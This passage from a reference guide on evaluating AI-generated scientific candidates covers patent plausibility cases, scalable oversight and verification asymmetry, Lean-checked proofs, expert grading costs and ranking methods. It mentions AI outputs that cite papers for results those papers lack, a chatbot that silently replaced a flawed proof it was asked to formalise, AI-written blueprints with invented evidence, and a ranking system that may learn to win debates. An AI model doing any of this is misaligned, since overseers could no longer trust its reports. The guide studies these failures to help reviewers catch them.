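The Enlarged Board avoided making plausibility the test. It called the word a "generic catchword" and pointed out that the Convention contains no such requirement. Boards had also applied the concept in incompatible ways. Some had accepted late data only if the original application gave a reason to believe in the effect, while others had accepted it unless there was a reason to doubt the effect. A third group had rejected the concept altogether. The new wording let the Enlarged Board answer without choosing among these approaches, but it is vague, and the Board conceded that some of its criteria were abstract.

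These two conditions apply to inventive step, the requirement that an invention not be obvious. The Board described a stricter rule for patents on new medical uses of known drugs. The application itself must establish the effect, particularly if a specialist would not otherwise find it credible, and later data cannot make up for a failure to do so. The stricter rule makes sense because the drug is already known and the inventor is adding only the new effect. The European Patent Office's *Evidence of therapeutic effect*, part of its digest of case law, shows how boards have applied the rule since. They do not always require experiments, and they allow later data to support an effect that the application already made credible. But one board held that an applicant cannot treat an effect as shown just because nobody has disproved it.

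National courts have read G 2/21 in different ways. Bristol-Myers Squibb's patent application for the blood thinner apixaban contained no test data for any compound. Foss-Solbrekk and colleagues report that the English courts found the patent invalid, while courts in Norway, Sweden, Spain, the Netherlands and Switzerland upheld it or the extended protection based on it. An overseer who uses the word "plausible" should therefore write down whether it means "there is a reason to believe this" or "there is no reason to doubt it". For AI-generated candidates the first is safer, because when 99 candidates in 100 fail, the absence of a specific objection is only weak evidence that a candidate will work.

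### Generics v. AstraZeneca: a successful drug with nothing behind it on paper

AstraZeneca asked the English Court of Appeal to adopt the looser reading in a case about its diabetes drug dapagliflozin. The court refused in July 2025. On 31 July the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal, which made the decision final.

The patent claimed that dapagliflozin blocks a protein that helps transport glucose, but it gave neither results for the drug nor a reason it should work. It described an assay, but the court read this as a description of a method, not a report of a positive result, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *Plausibility in the UK* (2025). AstraZeneca also argued that dapagliflozin resembled known blockers of the same protein. The court answered that small differences in structure can greatly change a drug's activity. Dapagliflozin lacked features that the known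 blockers shared, so a specialist would have had a positive reason to doubt it, and the patent would have failed under the looser standard too.

The revocation was not a judgment on the drug. The trial judge, Michael Tappin, acknowledged the drug's success and quoted a colleague's remark that "no judge wants to revoke a patent for a breakthrough", as JUVE Patent reports in *UK High Court revokes AstraZeneca's SPC and patent for diabetes drug dapagliflozin*.

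Lord Justice Arnold raised the possibility that the original applicant had deliberately left data out. Drug companies have a motive to do so, since publishing results for the best compound shows competitors where to look. Companies that sell AI-generated candidates may have the same motive. An overseer can respond by giving no weight to results that the proposer mentions but will not show.

### A promising result that a larger trial overturned

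Later evidence can also count against a candidate. In the EPO case T 0816/22, the patent claimed a treatment for kidney transplant rejection. It reported a pilot study that randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo, and it offered an explanation of how the drug worked. The opponent argued that the study was too small to show anything. The board assumed, without deciding the point, that the data and the explanation had made the effect plausible at the time of filing.

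A larger, phase III trial had since tested the same treatment and found no effect, even on the measure the patent used as a marker of rejection. The owner replied that it had stopped the trial for commercial reasons and that benefits might appear with longer follow-up. The board held that this did not dispel the serious doubts, which were based on verifiable facts, and the patent failed.

A plausible claim deserves consideration, but a better test can still show that it is wrong. In this case, a small trial with a sensible mechanism behind it was not strong enough evidence, and most AI-generated candidates will never have even that much.

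### Canada's three-part version

Canadian courts call their version of the test "sound prediction", and it is the easiest to turn into a checklist. The Supreme Court of Canada set it out in *Apotex v. Wellcome Foundation* (2002), a case about AZT. The drug had begun as an unsuccessful cancer treatment, and in March 1985 its owner applied to patent it for HIV, before it had results from patients. The court required three things:

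- **A factual basis.** Government scientists in the United States had found that AZT worked against the virus in human cells.
- **A sound line of reasoning from those facts to the claimed result.** The company understood how AZT stops the virus from copying its genetic material.
- **Proper disclosure.** The applicant had set out both the facts and the reasoning in the patent.

The court upheld the patent. It added that a challenger can still win by showing that the prediction was unsound when the applicant made it, even if it came true, or that the invention doesn't work, even if the prediction was sound. The first ground covers lucky guesses, and the second covers cases like the kidney treatment.

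Davis's application gave facts but did not state the reasoning that arguably lay behind it. Warner-Lambert's gave facts about a different kind of pain from the one it claimed to treat. AI-generated proposals will more often contain pages of reasoning but few facts that anyone can trace.

### Computer predictions as evidence

The EPO accepts any kind of evidence for a medical effect as long as the evidence reflects that effect. Its boards ask whether specialists accept the link between what the applicant has shown and the disease. A computer prediction can pass that test if the field already trusts the inference behind it.

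In 2011 the UK Supreme Court upheld a patent on a protein that Human Genome Sciences had found by comparing gene sequences on a computer. No experiment had shown what the protein did, but it clearly belonged to a family whose known members all acted on a certain type of immune cell. In an earlier European Patent Office case, Johns Hopkins University had assigned a molecule to a family of growth factors although its structure differed from theirs. The board found too little evidence that the molecule belonged to the family, and did not allow later results to make up for the lack.

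A trained model's prediction is a less familiar kind of inference. In a 2019 collection on AI-related inventions, the Japan Patent Office published a hypothetical example in which an applicant claims an adhesive based on a model's prediction about how it will set. The office would reject the claim because the applicant has not shown how accurate the model is and specialists do not already accept its predictions as a substitute for experiments.

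To give a prediction more weight, the developer should run the model on known cases that it did not learn from, preferably ones that resemble the new candidates, and report both how often it rejects real molecules and how often it passes others. In the running example, the filter passes 80% of the real molecules and 5% of the others, and a molecule that passes has a 14% chance of being real. If the filter passed 20% of the others, that chance would fall to about 4%. A developer who reports only that the model "recovers 80% of known drugs" has left out the share of other molecules it passes, which is the only difference between these two filters.

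Applicants may also describe experiments that nobody has run, which patent lawyers call prophetic examples. An EPO board accepted one in a patent on treating muscle spasms with botulinum toxin, because its opponents had no convincing evidence that the treatment would fail. Sumption later read that decision narrowly and insisted that the applicant must still give some reason to expect success. Language models write prophetic examples easily and don't always label them, so an overseer should require a label on every one.

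### The four evidence levels

The four evidence levels apply these doctrines to AI-generated candidates. They are this reference's own scale and have no legal standing.

| Evidence level | What the overseer has in hand | Example from the cases | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | The system's output, however detailed, with no reason that anyone can check | Dapagliflozin for diabetes, as the patent presented it | A place in the record |
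| Reasoned prediction | Checkable facts and a stated link from them to the claim, or a pass from a computer filter | Dasatinib for leukaemia | A place in the queue for testing |
| Tested result | The outcome of a stated test | Pregabalin for inflammatory pain in rats | A second test, and provisional recognition |
| Independently confirmed result | The same outcome from someone else, or from a method with different weaknesses | None, because patent law does not require it | Acceptance |

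The last column has one exception. A laboratory that wants to know how often a system is right has to test some candidates at random, including bare assertions.

Galantamine illustrates all four. Suppose an AI system had proposed it for Alzheimer's disease in January 1986. If the system had produced only the names of the drug and the disease and a confidence score, the overseer would have had an unsupported claim.

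The proposal becomes a reasoned prediction once somebody writes out the steps. Patients lack acetylcholine, and galantamine blocks the enzyme that breaks it down. When doctors gave galantamine with another drug to patients under anaesthesia, levels of hormones controlled by the brain rose, which suggests that galantamine gets into the brain. The last step is the assumption that more acetylcholine would help patients. A specialist can look up each step and see that this one is the weakest. Davis testified to having been unsure that drugs of this kind would ever work. That doubt doesn't disqualify the prediction, because a reasonable prospect is much less than certainty.

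The next step is the animal test that Davis described. Researchers damage a small area of an animal's brain so that the animal loses acetylcholine and has trouble learning, then see whether galantamine helps. If it does, the claim that the drug helps animals with this damage becomes a tested result. The claim that it helps patients is still a reasoned prediction, though with better support. If a second laboratory reproduces the result, the claim about animals reaches the top level, but the claim about patients still needs trials in patients. US approval, for mild to moderate disease, came fifteen years after Davis applied.

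An overseer should therefore assign a level to each claim about a molecule, not to the molecule itself, and must be able to lower that level when later evidence weakens the claim. After the phase III trial, the kidney treatment's earlier result still described what happened in a pilot study, but it no longer justified claiming that the treatment worked.

### Where the patent analogy fails

A patent lets its owner exclude everyone else from using an invention, normally for up to 20 years from filing. Courts therefore have good reason to be strict about early guesses and to judge them on the evidence available at the filing date, because otherwise applicants could file first and do the research afterwards. An overseer who pays for a test excludes nobody and can change the decision next month. The overseer can send back a proposal with a gap in its reasoning, and should use new data whether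 or not it supports the proposal.

This also means that a test needs less support than a patent does. Janssen's expert described galantamine as "worth the effort to check it out", and the court counted the remark against the patent, but an overseer choosing experiments is looking for candidates worth that effort. The support a test needs depends on what it costs, and a cheap enough test may need almost none. Bryson's objection still applies in full to recognition. Someone who gets credit for every guess that comes true has an incentive to guess as often as possible, and guessing with AI takes almost no effort. A dated record of what the proposer predicted, and why, lets the overseer tell a sound prediction from a lucky one once the results are in.

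Courts also have help that an overseer reviewing 10,000 molecules will not get. In a patent trial, an opponent with a lot of money at stake looks for flaws in the reasoning, and experts answer questions about it under oath.

The most serious difference is that a proposed mechanism used to be some evidence in itself, because a human chemist had put effort into it. A language model can write a fluent mechanism for almost any pairing of drug and disease. The text may look like a sound prediction, with facts, reasoning and citations, even if the drug has no chance of working.

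Tracing each cited fact to its source will catch some of the bad arguments. An overseer can also measure whether the arguments are informative. The same system can write arguments for drugs that have already succeeded or failed in trials, as long as it could not have learned the outcomes in training. Specialists then read the arguments without knowing the outcomes and mark the ones they find convincing. If they accept 80% of the arguments for drugs that worked and 5% of the arguments for drugs that failed, the arguments are as useful as the filter in the running example. If they accept 80% of both, a convincing argument leaves a molecule's chance of being real at its original 1%.

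## Estimating the cost of checking, and whether it is easier than proposing

A convincing argument can get a molecule tested sooner, but someone still has to pay for the test. In the running example, a first test of all 10,000 molecules would cost $20 million. Testing only the 575 that pass the filter would cost $1.15 million, but the laboratory has only $400,000.

Checking a candidate takes money, time and expert attention. How much it takes depends on the standard, since one assay costs much less than an independent confirmation. An estimate also has to include the candidates that fail, because the overseer must check those too. On the Erdős problems, mathematicians had to grade about 15 responses for each meaningful answer, and 40 for each one that seemed new. Before accepting a large set of candidates, an overseer can check twenty at random, record the hours and money spent, and scale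 up to the full set.

Many AI researchers expect the total to be manageable, because they think it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one.

### Why checking might be easier

Computer scientists make this idea precise with NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

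One such problem is whether a partly filled sudoku grid has a solution. The evidence is a completed grid. A computer checks that it keeps the given numbers and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. A 100 by 100 grid has only 300 rows, columns and boxes to check, each with 100 cells. Finding the completed grid is much harder, and the time every known method takes can grow exponentially with the size of the grid. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the hardest problems in NP, but nobody has proved it. The advantage also applies only to "yes" answers, because nobody knows a short piece of evidence that would always show that a puzzle has no solution.

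Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) extends the idea beyond computer science. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they couldn't build. Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wanted to use this to supervise AI systems on work too difficult for people to judge directly. For example, a person checking a large program written by one model will miss many bugs, but can confirm a bug fairly easily if a second model points to the faulty line and an input that makes it fail. Leike proposed working in levels, with people using assistants they can already judge to help them evaluate harder work. He conceded that it would be difficult to know when to trust an assistant at the higher levels.

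This method is better at rejecting candidates than at accepting them. One confirmed bug shows that a program is faulty, but a report of no bugs may only mean that the assistant missed them. To measure this problem, Leike described a test in which researchers plant a known flaw in some answers, randomly show each reviewer the original or the flawed version, and count how often reviewers find the flaw with and without help. In an earlier experiment on summaries, people found more flaws when they could read a model's critique. Leike also claimed that research is easier to evaluate than to produce, including AI alignment research, the case Joe Carlsmith has examined.

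### Wentworth's halting program

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that the argument from NP is circular, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of producing a computer program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Running the program may not settle the question, since one that is still running after a year could still stop later.

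An overseer can require a proof that each submitted program halts, rather than judge every possible program. If a proposer submits a program that searches for a contradiction in the ordinary axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one, the overseer can send it back and ask for a program with a proof. A program that counts down from 1,000 and stops at zero would qualify, since its proof takes one line. Under this rule, checking need never be harder than proposing, because if some method reliably finds proofs, the checker could ignore the submitted proof and run that method. The drawback is that the overseer will reject some programs that do halt, because nobody has proved that they do.

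The reply depends on the proposer being able to supply something like a proof, and software security shows how it can fail. A reviewer has to rule out flaws everywhere in a large program, because a careless or hostile supplier can make it insecure with just one. Anyone can confirm a reported flaw by running the attack, but no single demonstration shows that a program has none. Many scientific claims are general in the same way. "This drug is safe" covers every patient who will take it, and the proposer can't attach a proof. Wentworth's warning therefore still applies to most empirical claims, and the overseer has to settle for evidence that makes checking easier without completing it.

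### What makes a candidate cheap to check

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes how the effort of checking an answer, compared with producing it, varies by task. Checking a sudoku is much easier than solving it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some claims are far harder to check than to propose. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Fact-checking an essay can also take longer than writing it.

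Wei lists five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task, and they serve equally well as questions about a laboratory test:

- Does everyone agree on what a good answer is?
- Does a check take only seconds?
- Can many checks run at once?
- Does the result closely track real quality?
- Does it give a score that ranks answers, or only a pass or fail?

The assay in the running example might do well on agreement, parallel testing and ranking, but it is slow and wrongly passes 5% of the molecules that don't work.

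Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. If that is even roughly right, AI will improve fastest where answers are easy to check, so its record in mathematics is a poor guide to the quality of the molecules it proposes.

Some preparation can make later checks easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest and a good set of test cases does for a program. The net saving depends on how many candidates share the preparation. If a laboratory spent $100,000 developing a faster assay, that would add $10 to the cost of each test if it ran 10,000 tests, but $2,000 if it ran only 50.

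### Mathematics, where checking can be cheapest

In Lean, a program called the kernel checks each step of a formal proof against the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Mathematicians also share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems in Lean, which saves them from starting from scratch.

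On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no human-readable paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

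The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Their checks followed four questions from Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, whose Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) was published eight days before the proof appeared.

1. **Is the formal statement the right one?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before the proof.
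2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several separately written checkers accepted it. The extra checkers guard against a bug in the kernel, which is a real danger, since Lean has had one that could have let a false proof through.

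Checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis required modest computing for such an important result. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took under four minutes on 64. Compiling the source took about 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, according to the Chinese technology report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). By comparison, Alpöge had spent months working with Claude on the proof.

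Checking soon took even less computing time. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines. Jay reports that an ordinary 12-core computer can build it in one to two hours. Volunteers had tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code, but they could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled. Rewriting the argument shortened the proof far more. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran the short version through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it.

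### The price of checking a written proof

A proof in ordinary prose takes much more work to check. The First Proof project measures this on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. For the first round in February 2026, *First Proof* (2026) posed ten questions, with encrypted answers posted online. Google DeepMind says its agent Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result. The organisers did not grade that round, so the score reflects informal agreement among mathematicians.

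*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round, which was formally graded. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems, and 30 expert referees graded them without knowing which system had written which. At least two referees read each solution. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions.

The referees met for two days. If all 30 attended throughout, they spent about 60 working days on 39 solutions, or a day and a half of expert time on each. Producing a solution could be very cheap. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes one of the competing systems, reports that the system cost about $350 a problem and a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro about $12. On the nine problems compared, the system solved six and the single query four. Newer models may well do better, but experts would still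 have to check their solutions. At a day and a half each, the 719 manuscripts in OpenAI's October catalogue would take about 1,100 days of expert time, and research papers are often longer than First Proof's 12-page limit.

The referees also explained why the reading was slow. The AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and skim over the hardest ones. Some solutions cited papers for results that those papers did not contain. A reader therefore had to work out the hardest part of the argument to tell whether the solution included it.

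AI can help here in the way Leike hoped. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. Specialists can examine a reported gap much faster than they can read the whole proof, but they would still have had to read all 940 pages to accept it.

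### What a proof checker cannot settle

A proof checker takes the formal statement as given, so it can't catch a mistake in the statement itself. Buzzard's post shows how easy such a mistake is to make, using a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the obvious way of writing the theorem is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a proof of it.

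The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines and uses definitions that people had already checked. In November, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. An overseer should therefore count the lines a person has to read to understand the statement, because reading them can take more effort than running the checker.

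Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that left out the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code included these theorems. One paper claimed to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary.

Even when a Lean proof establishes the same theorem as a written proof, its argument may be different. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the same argument in Lean, but the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean confirmed the theorem without checking the faulty proof.

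Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. The paper uses four extra derivatives of a function to control one quantity, but the closest Lean result needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and the mismatch is no reason to doubt the machine-checked theorem. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's version of that step can't rely on the Lean check for it.

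A proof can also be correct without people understanding it. In August 2026, Tao warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain, and three months later they had one. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of AI models, but as of 22 November the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Tao wants mathematicians to consider a problem fully dealt with only when others have absorbed the solution and built it into the theory of the field, a slow process that depends on people.

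How much this matters depends on what the overseer needs. Someone who only wants to use the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another proof can do so now. A journal or prize committee that wants to reward new understanding may have to wait years.

### How other fields compare

The table sets mathematics beside other fields. Its times come from individual cases and are not averages.

| Field | Who or what checks | Time and cost | What a pass leaves open |
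|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker, plus a person who reads the statement | Riemann hypothesis: under 4 minutes for the fastest check (Sutherland), 21 hours to compile (Jay) | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether anyone understands the proof |
| Written proof | Expert referees | About 1.5 expert days per solution, estimated from Abouzaid and colleagues | Errors that the referees missed |
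| Software | A set of tests, then users | Quick once the tests exist (Wei) | Inputs that no test covers, and hidden security flaws |
| Machine-learning experiment | Another team that reruns the code | Up to the full computing cost of the original run | Whether the result holds for other data and random seeds |
| Simulation | A computer model of the physics or chemistry | Low enough to screen a whole candidate set, if the model is simple | Whether the real material behaves like the model |
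| Wet-lab assay | Technicians and instruments | Weeks per compound in *Wyeth v. Abbott* | Whether the effect is genuine and carries over to patients |
| Clinical trial | Doctors, patients and regulators | Years; galantamine was approved 15 years after Davis's patent application | Rare harms, long-term effects and other groups of patients |

Cheap checks can remove many failures before the expensive checks begin, as the filter does in the running example. How many they remove depends on their error rates. More computing power will speed up the checks in the first five rows, except for the experts' reading. It will speed up the last two less, because they depend on how fast cells grow and patients respond.

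### Making the proposer lower the cost

An overseer can require candidates in a form that is easy to check, such as a formal proof in mathematics. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results in Lean. An overseer can reasonably expect a proposer with thousands of AI-generated proofs to do the same.

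The request should also cover how easily others can run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An overseer can ask for a proof that runs on an ordinary computer, with a short separate file containing the theorem's statement. The overseer should also run the code in isolation, since AI-generated code could in principle delete files.

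Demanding formal proofs of everything at once would be a mistake. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that a poor one would probably do lasting damage. The danger for an individual overseer is that a rushed formal proof brings thousands of lines of new definitions that somebody has to read.

To check computational work, a reviewer needs code that runs, along with the data, random seeds and logs. For laboratory work, the reviewer needs the raw instrument readings, including those from failed runs, because a summary graph can hide a bad control or an excluded sample. Raw data lets the reviewer redo the analysis without repeating the experiment, though it can't show that the experiment was sound.

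Ma proposes something similar for arguments. An author may know which evidence supports which claim, but when the paper presents the argument as continuous prose, every reviewer has to work out the connections again. Ma's "blueprints" record these connections as a graph, with separate entries for claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and labelled links showing which entries support or contradict each other. The author does this work once, which saves time for every later reader. Ma borrowed the idea from a tool that Lean users use to divide a long proof into small pieces. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) uses such a graph to divide Alpöge's argument into 14 components and mark which parts a computer has checked separately.

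In the running example, a blueprint for one molecule might contain the claim that the molecule blocks an enzyme, a link to the assay readings, and the assumption that the sample was pure. A reviewer who doubts the purity can attach an objection to the claim without reading the rest. Ma's software also warns about some structural faults, such as a claim marked as supported with no linked evidence.

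### When the structure is fake

An AI system can produce a neat blueprint as easily as a fluent paper. It can invent evidence or hide the hardest step inside one large entry. Ma accepts this objection and replies only that a blueprint commits the proposer to specific links, which a reviewer can test one at a time. Automatic warnings can flag a missing link but not bad evidence. Ma also says researchers have not fully tested whether blueprints save reviewers time.

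The reply is much stronger if each piece of evidence leads to something outside the blueprint that the overseer can check, such as a proof that compiles, code that reproduces a number, or a sample that another laboratory can measure. A tidy diagram alone should not raise a candidate's evidence level.

Spot checks can then catch widespread fabrication with little work. Suppose a blueprint cites 20 pieces of evidence and five are invented. A reviewer who checks four at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one fake, and checking eight raises that to 95%. But if only one is invented, eight checks will find it just 40% of the time. The reviewer should always check every item the main claim depends on, and choose the others at random after the proposer has submitted the blueprint. A single invented item is a good reason to stop accepting candidates from the same source until someone has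 found out how it got there.

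## Ranking candidates for testing

A laboratory with 10,000 candidate molecules and $400,000 can test only 200 of them at $2,000 each. The simplest rule for choosing is to test a candidate when its chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the cost of the test. A molecule with a 1% chance is then worth testing only if success is worth more than $200,000. With a 14% chance, the threshold falls to about $14,000. The value of success should be net of later costs, such as confirming a hit. If more candidates pass than the budget covers, the laboratory should start with those that offer the most expected value per dollar.

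Tomašev and colleagues want an AI agent to make this comparison itself when it proposes an experiment. They warn that impact is often hard to estimate in advance and that some outcomes have no common measure. An overseer who can't assign a dollar value to success can still rank candidates by chance of success per dollar spent, as long as the successes would be about equally valuable.

### What the filter is worth

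The computer filter in the running example leaves 575 molecules, of which 80, or about 14%, are real. If the laboratory draws its 200 tests at random from those 575, it will test about 28 real molecules, compared with two if it draws from all 10,000. The cost per real molecule falls from $200,000 to about $14,000. The filter wrongly rejects 20 real molecules, and about 52 more pass but go untested because the money runs out.

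Adding a second filter with the same error rates would leave 64 real molecules and about 25 others, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's. The laboratory could test all 89 for $178,000. In practice, filters trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain will be smaller. Running both filters on molecules with known results will show how much their mistakes overlap.

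### Near-duplicates, informative failures and long shots

The simple rule treats candidates as independent, but AI systems often produce many variants of one idea. Suppose 40 molecules share a core structure that has a 20% chance of working. If it does, each molecule has a 50% chance of working; otherwise none of them work. Each molecule then has a 10% chance of success overall, so the simple rule ranks it below an unrelated molecule with a 14% chance.

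Testing all 40 at once would produce four successes on average, but would produce none at least 80% of the time. Forty unrelated molecules, each with a 10% chance of success, would all fail less than 2% of the time.

A better plan is to test five of the 40 first. If all five fail, the chance that the core works drops from 20% to under 1%, and the laboratory can skip the other 35 and save $70,000. If any of the five succeeds, the laboratory tests the rest. Leaving aside assay errors, this plan takes about 12 tests on average and finds about four working molecules, or one for every three tests. Unrelated molecules, each with a 14% chance of working, take about seven tests per success. The family should therefore go first, even though each member is less likely to work than an unrelated molecule, because the laboratory can use the early results to decide whether to test the rest.

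Bayesian optimisation automates this kind of planning. As Huang, Lee and Woo (2026) explain in their survey *Idea Generation in AI for Science*, a statistical model predicts the results of possible experiments, and a selection rule balances promising options against uncertain ones that would improve the model more. After each test, the model updates its predictions. The method can only search a space that somebody has already defined, such as a range of temperatures and concentrations, so it can't propose a new kind of candidate.

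Candidates with a small chance of a large payoff are harder to judge. A molecule with a 1% chance of being worth $1 million has an expected value of $10,000, compared with $7,000 for a 14% chance of $50,000. But if the true chance is 0.1%, the expected value is only $1,000, less than the cost of the test. Hardly anyone can tell 1% from 0.1% by reading a proposal, and proposers have an incentive to claim a large payoff.

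A better argument for testing some long shots is that the ranking may be wrong about unfamiliar candidates. Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI systems will favour whatever is easy to measure, and that heavy use of similar models will narrow the range of ideas. They point out that peer reviewers initially rejected many papers that are now famous. A laboratory that tests only its top-ranked candidates will never discover such a bias. It can set aside a fixed share of its budget for long shots, so that they don't crowd out other candidates.

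### Why the top score is too high

A candidate's score is partly real merit and partly error. Even if the errors average to zero over the whole set, the top candidate probably got there with the help of a large error in its favour.

The size of the effect is easy to work out if true values and errors are independent and both follow bell curves. Let *s* be a candidate's score, *v* its true value and *e* the error, all measured from the average of the set, so that *s* = *v* + *e*. The best estimate of the true value is then:

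estimated *v* = *s* × variance of *v* ÷ (variance of *v* + variance of *e*)

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a candidate's true value is on average half its score. Suppose true values and errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 14. The highest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the top score at about 54. The table repeats the calculation for smaller sets, in points above the average.

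| Candidates scored | Top score | True value of the top scorer | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 15 |
| 100 | 35 | 18 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 54 | 27 | 39 |

Scoring more candidates finds better ones, but it also increases how much the top score overstates a candidate's quality, from 11 points to 27. When a developer advertises the top score from a huge candidate set, a good deal of that score is due to luck.

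The correction, called shrinkage, multiplies each score's distance from the average by the fraction in the formula. An overseer can estimate the fraction from earlier candidates by plotting their measured results against their scores and taking the slope of the best-fitting line. The earlier candidates should resemble the new ones.

If every score shrinks by the same fraction, the order stays the same, but fewer candidates pass the cost rule. The order can change if less reliable scores shrink more than others. For example, if a crude model's scores shrink to one quarter of their original value and a better model's shrink to three quarters, a 40 from the crude model becomes 10, while a 24 from the better model becomes 18.

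Halving can still be too small a correction. If a fault in the scoring program inflates the scores of a few candidates, they may fill all the top places with almost no real merit, so a chemist should look at the highest scorers before paying to test them.

### Tournaments between hypotheses

Hypotheses written in words have no natural score, so many AI systems have a language model compare them two at a time. Testing every pair among 10,000 candidates would take nearly 50 million comparisons. A Swiss tournament, which matches candidates with similar records, needs only 5,000 per round.

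Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that proposes research hypotheses, ranks them with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. When two hypotheses are compared, the winner gains points and the loser drops points, and an upset moves the ratings more than an expected win. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking improved when the model argued the merits of both hypotheses in a simulated debate. The debate also made the model less likely to favour a hypothesis because of its position in the prompt.

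Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose as the system spent more time on them. This is weak evidence that the hypotheses became more likely to be true, because the ratings come from a language model's judgments. The system also uses patterns of wins and losses to improve its hypotheses, so it may partly be learning to win debates.

Gottweis and colleagues asked biomedical experts to rank the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other AI models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Four equally good systems would each average 2.5, so the lead was small. A panel of four language models also preferred Co-Scientist on 15 goals. The researchers say that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings, but they caution that these evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions and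 call for measures beyond current ranking systems.

None of this compares the ratings with experimental results. For the first laboratory tests, on leukaemia, cancer specialists chose five of the 30 top-ranked drug candidates. Some of the five worked in cells, but without tests of lower-ranked drugs, nobody can tell whether higher-rated drugs were more likely to work.

An Elo rating is also purely relative, so one hypothesis in a set will finish first even if all of them are wrong. An overseer can't use a rating in the cost rule until tests have shown how often candidates with similar ratings succeed.

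### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Experts who read proposals may judge them no better than a language model does. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford tested this in two linked studies of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.

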